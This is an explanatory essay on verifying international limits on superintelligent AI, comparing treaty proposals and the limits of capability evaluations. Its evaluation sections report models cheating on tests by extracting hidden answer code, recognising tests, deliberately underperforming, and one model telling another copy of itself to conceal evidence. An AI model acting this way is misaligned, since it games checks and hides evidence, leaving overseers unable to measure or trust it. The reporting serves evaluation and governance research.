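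These actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The draft describes them as a last resort. Except in an emergency, they would follow measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state taking such action would have to limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop when the threat had ended. The other parties would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression.

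Countries outside the agreement would be targets too. Leaving wouldn't help, because a departing state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Member states could make and own AI chips under supervision, which the authors see as an incentive to join. The authors also acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

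Scher and colleagues mention force explicitly because they think deterrence works better when everyone understands the consequences. But the draft makes it easier to attack a site than to inspect it. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, while any member state could launch a Protective Action on "credible evidence" and face the Council's review afterwards. That review would also need consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A government that could not get inspectors into a suspicious building might have to either do nothing or destroy it.

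### Miotti's coalition

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI once proposed a treaty closer to the MIRI draft than what he supports now. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) made a limit on training compute the main provision and called for negotiations on an international agency to enforce it. The treaty would also have protected whistleblowers and committed its members to avoid an AI arms race.

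In June 2026, Miotti argued in the online magazine Persuasion for an international treaty to ban superintelligence itself. Some press summaries credit that article to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, but a critical reply in the same magazine, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, attributes it to Miotti. His September article in TIME, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

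In an article for the British broadcaster LBC that month, Miotti described superintelligence as swarms of autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. He wanted the United States and its allies to ban it at home and then seek bilateral agreements with other countries, backed by "credible deterrence". He rejected a global regulator and proposed that a "coalition of strong countries" use its control over the supply of chips and compute to make sure that nobody else built superintelligence. AI development for defence and economic competition would continue.

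Miotti's plan would be easier to start than MIRI's because it needs neither a new international body nor, at first, China's consent. But it offers much less verification and gives China no way to check an American laboratory. MIRI's draft would put Chinese inspectors inside American data centres, which Washington would surely dislike, but it would give Beijing something in return for its restraint. China is also developing its own chip industry, which could reduce the leverage Miotti's plan relies on.

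The LBC article gives no limit on FLOP or the number of chips. If members of the coalition kept training large models for their armed forces, they would need a way to assure one another that none of these models was becoming a superintelligence. Without a numerical limit, they would have to measure what the models could do.

### What the advocates concede

The MIRI researchers acknowledge the drawbacks of their plan. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Industry and financial markets would suffer. Centralising computing and tracking researchers would also give governments power they could misuse. The researchers reply that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence. This comparison is odd, since they also think developers are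 not on track to make such a system obedient.

Inspection could leak commercial or military secrets. To reduce this risk, the draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from training sites. Sensitive facilities could use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. But a government would most likely put a secret project in one of these facilities, and the authors worry that other states would resent the unequal treatment.

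They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", meaning late 2025. It relies on AI development continuing to need large numbers of specialised chips. A different approach that needed only a small team and ordinary computers would defeat much of the monitoring. It also assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. If Burnham was right in November 2026 that AI was close to improving itself, inspectors would have to monitor what existing models were doing as well as watch for new ones. The authors concede that this is much harder, and that leaving the world's chips intact might let a violator move quickly.

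The most immediate obstacle is political will. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* said in 2025 that the will for such an agreement did not exist, and it still said so when it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. MIRI replies that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis or a near miss suddenly changes their minds. Miotti already sees signs of this, pointing out that signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence range from Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Their signatures show that the concern crosses party lines, but don't commit any government to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

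Scher and his co-authors sketch a six-stage path to the full agreement because they don't expect states to adopt it all at once. The path begins with a joint American and Chinese promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Each country would start tracking its own chips, and later countries would notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits on training in the third stage and apply them in the fourth.

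## The case for narrower limits that can be checked now

MIRI's researchers treat notification of large training runs as an early step towards a halt, but two governments could agree on notification alone. Supporters of this third position want states to agree now on measures they can verify, and to postpone a ban on superintelligence or do without one.

Even notification would go well beyond what the United States and China have agreed. At their September 2026 meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to continue a dialogue on AI, and Washington also announced a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Neither measure includes verification or enforcement, or restrains either country's AI development.

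### Declaring a training run in advance

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, described a more demanding agreement in War on the Rocks in August 2026. The United States and China would choose a level of training compute, and developers would have to declare any run above it on the chips the agreement covers and accept monitoring before starting. The agreement would not limit the size of declared runs, so even a run a hundred times over MIRI's ceiling would be lawful if it was declared and monitored.

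National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrow reports drawn from these records and compare them with chip inventories. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat could request managed access, which is a visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley offers this as a test case. A working agreement would also need the other countries that host chips and cloud services.

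Each side would get warning of what the other was doing. This is weaker than a cap because development continues, but a government might accept it more readily. The government would give up the chance to surprise its rival, but would no longer have to start a crash programme whenever it heard a rumour. Daley thinks this exchange makes sense if neither side expects a small lead to last and if a crash programme would cost more than concealment is worth. If a large lead could bring permanent dominance, the country in front would have no reason to join.

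That condition may already be unmet. War on the Rocks reported that Trump has said of the rivalry with China, "whoever wins AI wins". A president who believes this has little reason to give Beijing advance notice.

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Whether they are right depends on how much a government gains by racing while its rival holds back. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If p is the probability that its rival complies, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is then the better choice whenever p is above two-thirds, and verification can give the government that much confidence in its rival's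 compliance.

But if racing alone is worth 5, racing is better whatever p is. Proof that the other side is complying then only reveals an opportunity to cheat. Verification would help only if the other side could detect cheating early and respond strongly enough to remove the gain. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accordingly proposes a pact that combines shared warning signs with enforceable brakes, and argues that it would not require trust.

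### Three inspections or seven

Daley's main historical example is the 1963 dispute over how many nuclear test inspections to allow each year. Khrushchev offered three, and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and inspectors sent to look for tests could also spy. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley points out that no technical expert had worked out either one.

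The treaty that followed banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could look for explosions with its own instruments.

Both sides of the AI debate can cite this history. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the narrower treaty, and it ended their tests in the atmosphere, which had spread radioactive fallout around the world. But they then carried out well over a thousand underground tests and kept improving their weapons. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI's researchers believe, an AI agreement that left out whatever was hard to check could leave most of the danger unaddressed.

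Opponents of a complete test ban also argued on technical grounds that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents assumed conditions that favoured the cheat, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects the same dispute over a compute threshold. Negotiators will have to decide how large a hidden run the system must detect, how quickly and with what probability, and how to count a run split across several sites. Some objections will identify real defects, and others will set impossible standards in order to block the agreement.

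A paper from the US National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) claims that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. According to the paper, American companies would largely obey the rules because courts enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. If so, that is a good reason to distrust any agreement that relies on each country to police itself, and Daley's agreement relies on national law for its records. But this difference doesn't show what Beijing intends, and it is also a reason to check those records against chip inventories and site visits.

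Panda draws a different lesson from nuclear verification, which is to avoid planning around the worst case. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* makes a similar point about New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026. The two countries accepted inspections of only part of their arsenals, supplemented by data exchanges. The article suggests that states would likewise only need to submit their riskiest AI models for testing. Partial inspection would be harder to apply to AI than the article implies, because a state that wanted to cheat would withhold its riskiest model.

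### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

A large AI data centre is easier to see than a biological laboratory, but it is harder to interpret than a missile silo because the same chips can do commercial, scientific and military work. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. A rival could also learn from the answers how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

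Even summaries can reveal sensitive information. A series of reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages may show that its hardware is unreliable. An analyst could combine these reports with satellite images, electricity use and hiring to estimate when the next model is due. Better AI would make such inferences easier, so a government also has to consider what a rival could learn by applying future systems to data stored today.

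Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

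Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means that a monitoring method should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else at the site and let the inspected state check what it collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that it is still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, which is far short of a whole monitoring system. Daley also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating before governments commit to positions, and to publish their conclusions and margins of error without explaining how to evade monitoring.

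The loop is plausible, but Daley gives no case in which better instruments kept negotiators from reaching an agreement. His own precedent for joint testing suggests the opposite. An international group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing concepts that later went into the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. AI negotiators can't wait two decades, so he proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. Panda similarly recommends preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Some of this cooperation has started in published research. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), American, Chinese and other researchers jointly examine what the two countries could verify.

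### Auditing the developer

Daley's agreement tracks chips. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly focus on developers instead, arguing that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audits.

If a rule about process required a developer to complete certain tests before enlarging a model, an auditor could check the dates and records without deciding whether the model was superintelligent. But a developer could follow every step and still produce a dangerous system, or hide a second project. Another government would also need a reason to believe the auditors, such as having some of its own among them.

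Neither country is well prepared for even this much. The incident channel needs information that the leading companies do not provide, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. No American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The voluntary accord that several of them signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to find and fix safety problems but not to report them to a regulator. The main American agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. Chinese officials have more power over companies, but several agencies share responsibility for oversight, and some lack technical skill. Many of China's best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal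 logs.

Governments could remove most of the obstacles to verifying narrower limits with ordinary laws and money. For now, calling these limits checkable means only that verifying them would take less invention than verifying a ban on superintelligence.

### Is warning enough?

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence object that a warning agreement would let capability keep rising while the opportunity to control it disappears. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that AI hardware will spread, that supply chains will become harder to control and that AI will speed up its own development. Some of these changes could make robust verification impossible. Better algorithms and data would also make a model trained at MIRI's ceiling more capable, perhaps much more capable, by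 the time the ceiling took effect.

This complicates MIRI's own staged path, which starts with tracking chips and notifying other countries and applies limits only later. Each year spent on the early stages would make the later limits less effective unless negotiators lowered them. The path still has an advantage over a permanent warning agreement, because its stages lead to a halt and would create the registers and inspection methods that a halt needs.

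Daley concedes part of the objection when he writes that training compute won't work as a warning sign forever, because models can gain new abilities from extra computation at inference, without a new training run. Monitors would also have to find a forbidden run before the developer finished and copied the model, so he wants monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and penalties that increase in steps, such as closer inspection or loss of market access.

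Even a government that received a warning would have few good options. It could speed up its own programme, which would make the race worse. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. josefely (2026) also argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a unilateral slowdown does not work. A warning is most useful if the two governments have already agreed how they will respond together.

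Supporters of narrower limits reply that a ban nobody can verify may collapse or never be signed. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI with his brother Edouard, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI disaster that kills many people. Even then, Harris said, the United States would lack the technology to be confident that China had stopped, so the brothers want the country to prepare enforcement tools beforehand.

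The Senate's record gives him some support. The Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban in 1999, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify it. Presidents can make many international agreements without a Senate vote, but the next president can abandon them just as easily. A country could also join a ban and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the convention that prohibited such weapons.

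This reply works better against a ban that relies on measuring capability than against MIRI's draft, which would have inspectors count chips and watch training runs, much as Daley's secretariat would. MIRI's researchers and Daley want to use similar evidence. They differ over whether states could obtain enough of it to enforce a halt, and over how long it will remain useful. Together with the critics of any capability ban, they disagree on these questions of fact:

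- Can an inspector measure what a model is able to do, including abilities that its developer has hidden or has not yet drawn out?
- Does a limit on training compute still restrain capability when algorithms improve and models gain from more computation at inference?
- Can states find one another's AI chips and tell whether they are training a new model or running an old one?
- Can anyone monitor a ban on AI research, which may involve only a few people and a modest number of chips?
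- Would employees, scientists or other citizens reveal a violation that their own government wanted to hide?
- Would governments let foreign inspectors near their most valuable models and data centres?
- How large a violation must other states be able to detect, and how early, to stop it from succeeding?

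## Can inspectors measure how capable a model is

To find out what a model can do, an inspector would run a capability evaluation, in which the model attempts a set of tasks under controlled conditions. Developers and outside testers already run such tests on many leading models, and a treaty body could copy their methods. Although these methods are good at showing that a model has a capability, they are bad at showing that it lacks one, which is what a government accused of breaking a capability ban would need to show.

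### From tasks to a score

One of the most widely cited evaluations comes from the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how testers calculate the number. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long.

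A model can't attempt such a task by itself, so testers put it inside a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. They use a small practice set to choose a scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. This work is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance. The model then attempts each task in the main set six times, within limits on time and the amount of text, and human reviewers examine any run that looks like cheating. The process takes at least a week or two.

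The last step is to fit a curve. If t is the time a task takes people and h is the model's horizon, the estimated chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, a model with a ten-hour horizon would still complete one in five tasks that take people 40 hours. A violator who could recognise a good result might run the model many times and keep the successes, so a horizon just under a legal limit would not be very reassuring. Repetition doesn't always help, though. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

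The horizon also applies only to the kind of task in the test set. In another note that January, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that depends on looking at a computer screen, and a horizon of about two minutes for one model making coffee. A ban that refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks" would need many such test sets and a rule for combining the results.

### Tests can convict but not acquit

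When a model completes a task, an inspector learns that it can do that task, at least under those conditions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on the model's capabilities. The inspector learns much less from a failure, because the testers may have supplied the wrong tools or asked in the wrong way.

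Let S(m, e) be the score of model m with set-up e, which includes the prompts, the tools and any further training. The best score an inspector finds can only be lower than, or equal to, the best score possible:

max S(m, e) over the set-ups tried ≤ max S(m, e) over all set-ups.

A capability ban concerns the most a model can do with any set-up. An inspector can show a violation by finding one set-up that takes the model over the line, but to show that the model complies, the inspector needs an upper bound on its capability, which means being confident that no set-up would take it over. The summary of the American bill limits the search to "easy" modifications, but there are still far more of those than anyone could try.

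Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how much tests can understate a model's ability. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached a model's best performance, and a model may also learn a missing skill from material it reads during a long task.

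To assess the risk of misuse by criminals, testers only have to be better than the criminals at drawing out a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could in principle outdo amateurs, but doubt they could outdo a well-funded state. Even if they could, their tests would not rule out danger from a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

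Both authors worked at MIRI, and the weakness of testing strengthens MIRI's case for a halt. But the GPT-4 Turbo result does not depend on their views. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by their colleague Scher (2026), cites their paper for the claim that establishing an upper bound is still not feasible.

A government accused on the basis of a lower bound could also argue that success in a test may not carry over to real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that METR's software tasks are contrived and that it timed a small, biased sample of people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that models manage much shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmarks suggest. METR itself accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than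 it is and clean tasks make it look stronger, but the two errors need not cancel out.

### Three scores for one model

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

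| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because discarding the runs left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

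Suppose a treaty set the limit at 50 hours. Under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the model would be legal, because even the top of the interval is below the limit. If inspectors counted cheating as success, the model would be far over the limit, and if they discarded the runs, they could not tell whether it was legal. Treaty negotiators could choose one rule in advance, but each has a drawback. Counting a run as a success when the model found the answer key exaggerates its ability to do a week's work. Counting the run as a failure ignores the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in a system built to constrain it. That ability might matter more than the length of the task under the British draft, where the test is whether a system could "circumvent" the police and the intelligence services. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often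 a model cheats, so an inspector's phrasing could affect the verdict.

METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on this evidence is reasonable for an adviser working with a cooperative company, but a rival government would probably reject scores supplied by a party it suspects, and a long-term trend is poor evidence that no sudden advance has occurred. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

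### Two harnesses on the same day

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks for general reasoning, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, and cheating was not the problem. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with humans.

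ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, which is how OpenAI designed the model to work. Testers varied the reasoning effort too, a setting for how much the model reasons before answering.

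| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model scored from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same games, depending on the set-up. The best result cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 spent on the best result with the Standard harness, so an inspector could not assume that spending more on a test would reveal more of the model's ability.

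If the legal limit were 80%, Astra would exceed it on only one of the two harnesses. ARC Prize has good reason to publish both figures, because the Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies and the Provider Adapter shows what a model does with its maker's own features. A ban on what a system *can* do would have to use the higher figure, which an inspector could have found only by knowing how the developer meant the model to run.

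In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when engineers let the model keep its reasoning and condense its history. The company had a commercial interest in a high score. Under a capability ban, it would have an interest in a low one and could leave inspectors to find the right settings themselves. People also confuse these results when nobody is trying to mislead them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses.

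A score of 99.9% would not establish whether Astra "matches or exceeds" humans, either. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, but ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most human work. A score so close to 100% also leaves no room to measure a stronger model.

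### Above 16 hours

METR's test set has a less obvious ceiling. On 8 May, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a model's horizon, testers need some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, but few of METR's tasks take people more than a working day.

The estimates were already uncertain below that point. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR also estimated that noise in the human times might justify lowering leading models' horizons by about a further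 30%, though it could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

These are ordinary scientific corrections, but they would cause trouble in a treaty. A model's measured score might fall from 12 hours one month to 9.6 the next, even though the model hadn't changed. If the legal limit were ten hours, an inspector would have to withdraw an accusation already made against a state. If the limit were 30 hours, the inspector could report only that the model was beyond the range the test can measure reliably.

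METR has since lengthened the scale by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. So testers can still find research tasks that current models fail, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to set a limit. But in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. People have to judge the results of open-ended tasks, and judges from rival countries could disagree. A halt in development would at least give the people who write tests time to catch up.

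### Models that recognise a test

All these results depend on the model trying to do well. That is harder to assume when a model can recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and GPT-6 Astra's testers had a similar problem. Scher, citing 2026 documents from Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory, says the field lacks evaluation techniques that remain reliable as models become more aware of being tested.

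Inspectors could underestimate a model's ability if it sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. A model's awareness that it is being tested does not by itself spoil the measurement. In experiments that the evaluation group Apollo Research published in late 2024, some leading models deliberately did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of that skill. The experimenters had set up that incentive, so the result shows that models can sandbag but is weak evidence of how often they do so unprompted. A capability ban would create a similar, real incentive for the model and for a government that wants its model to look weak.

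One countermeasure is to train a model briefly on the task being tested, so that its results reflect what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for skills that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known security flaws. It fails for superhuman abilities, which are the ones a ban on superintelligence targets, because nobody can supply the training examples.

OpenAI had reported incidents in which Sol tried to deceive people or get round restrictions, including a type in which it told another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was so easy to notice. If a later model behaved much better, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A treaty inspector would have the same reason to doubt a clean test result.

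### Evaluations as an alarm

Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research. One is to test models for unexplained gains in capability, which does not require an upper bound on what they can do. If an agreement has frozen computing power, algorithms and data, models should stop improving, so an improvement suggests that somebody has broken a rule.

The alarm depends on how ability changes over time, which testers seem to measure better than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's results with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the horizon's doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The analysis is by a single blogger, who says one possible bias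 that could change the doubling time remains untested.

Even so, inspectors would need to choose carefully which rise in a model's time horizon triggers an alarm. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's 228 tasks and found that a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. An alarm that went off at every doubling would therefore be more sensitive in some parts of the range than in others.

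A gain can also have a lawful explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score nearly tripled with no new training, and MIRI's draft would let people keep running existing models. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell which gains are unexplained, because researchers predict ability so poorly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. From data up to April 2026, the researchers made a median forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. By September, they estimated that Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes, and their test set was close to the limit of what it could measure.

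Some invented numbers show what an alarm could justify. Suppose the parties think there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating. Testers would notice an unexplained gain in 80% of cases where it was, and would see one for innocent reasons in 20% of cases where it was not. After an alarm, the chance of a breach is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

That is a strong reason to ask questions and send inspectors, but a weak basis for sanctions or an attack on a data centre. Scher likewise writes that test results can "only indicate a need for further investigation".

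The alarm also fails if nobody shows the inspectors the model. Anthropic recently provided a fairly clear example without breaking any law. Between July and October 2026 it finished training three internal models that it did not release, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. The acceleration became clear only with the internal models included. Outsiders learned of it because Anthropic gave METR access, which a covert project would not do.

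### Tripwires

The best case for measuring capability is that the parties could set a tripwire at a level of ability well below superintelligence and stop any model that reached it. Inspectors would then not need to find the exact point at which a system becomes superintelligent. If measurements may be wrong by a factor of 2.3, a treaty meant to keep models below ten hours could forbid any model that measured above 4.3 hours. This would catch some harmless models, as MIRI's low limit on training would.

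The test could also cover a single ability that leads towards superintelligence. Automating AI research is the obvious choice because it could speed up progress on other abilities, and ControlAI's draft already treats it as an offence. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below some threshold on tests of AI research. Such tests would be easier to agree on than a test of general intelligence because they involve specific tasks, such as running experiments and improving training code. But as Scher acknowledges, a low score would still give only a lower bound on the model's ability.

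A tripwire ability also has to appear before the dangerous ability it warns of. Barnett and Thiergart object that it may appear only shortly before, or at the same time if a single advance produces both. Testing more often helps in the first case but not in the second. *Declare and Justify* (2024) therefore proposes requiring developers to state the assumptions behind their evaluations, and halting development if they cannot adequately justify them.

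AI companies have already written some tripwires into their policies, and one of them was tested in practice in 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if its capabilities are advancing, or are about to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI and not extra computing power.

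In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It then gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR's overall estimate for October was about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and it attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the test scores also fit a speed-up of 1.4, if Mythos got a one-off boost from an unusually large training run.

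METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thought that Anthropic had crossed it by the time METR reported. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, it conceded in a later filing that it had met it.

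So this tripwire worked, but slowly and with a cooperative company, and outsiders had to take much of the result on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. Inspectors working for rival governments would need to see this evidence, and their governments could use it to speed up their own AI development.

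The quantity a treaty limits matters as much as the number it sets. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, yet overall progress had only doubled. Cotra shows how both could be true, since research staff are only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms are only one input to capability. For overall progress to double, progress in algorithms must speed up by perhaps two to three times. In her simple model, where researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, the required increase in effective labour is the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder over time, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. A treaty that said only that AI must not "double the speed of research" could therefore mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling overall progress, which are quite different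 stages of automation.

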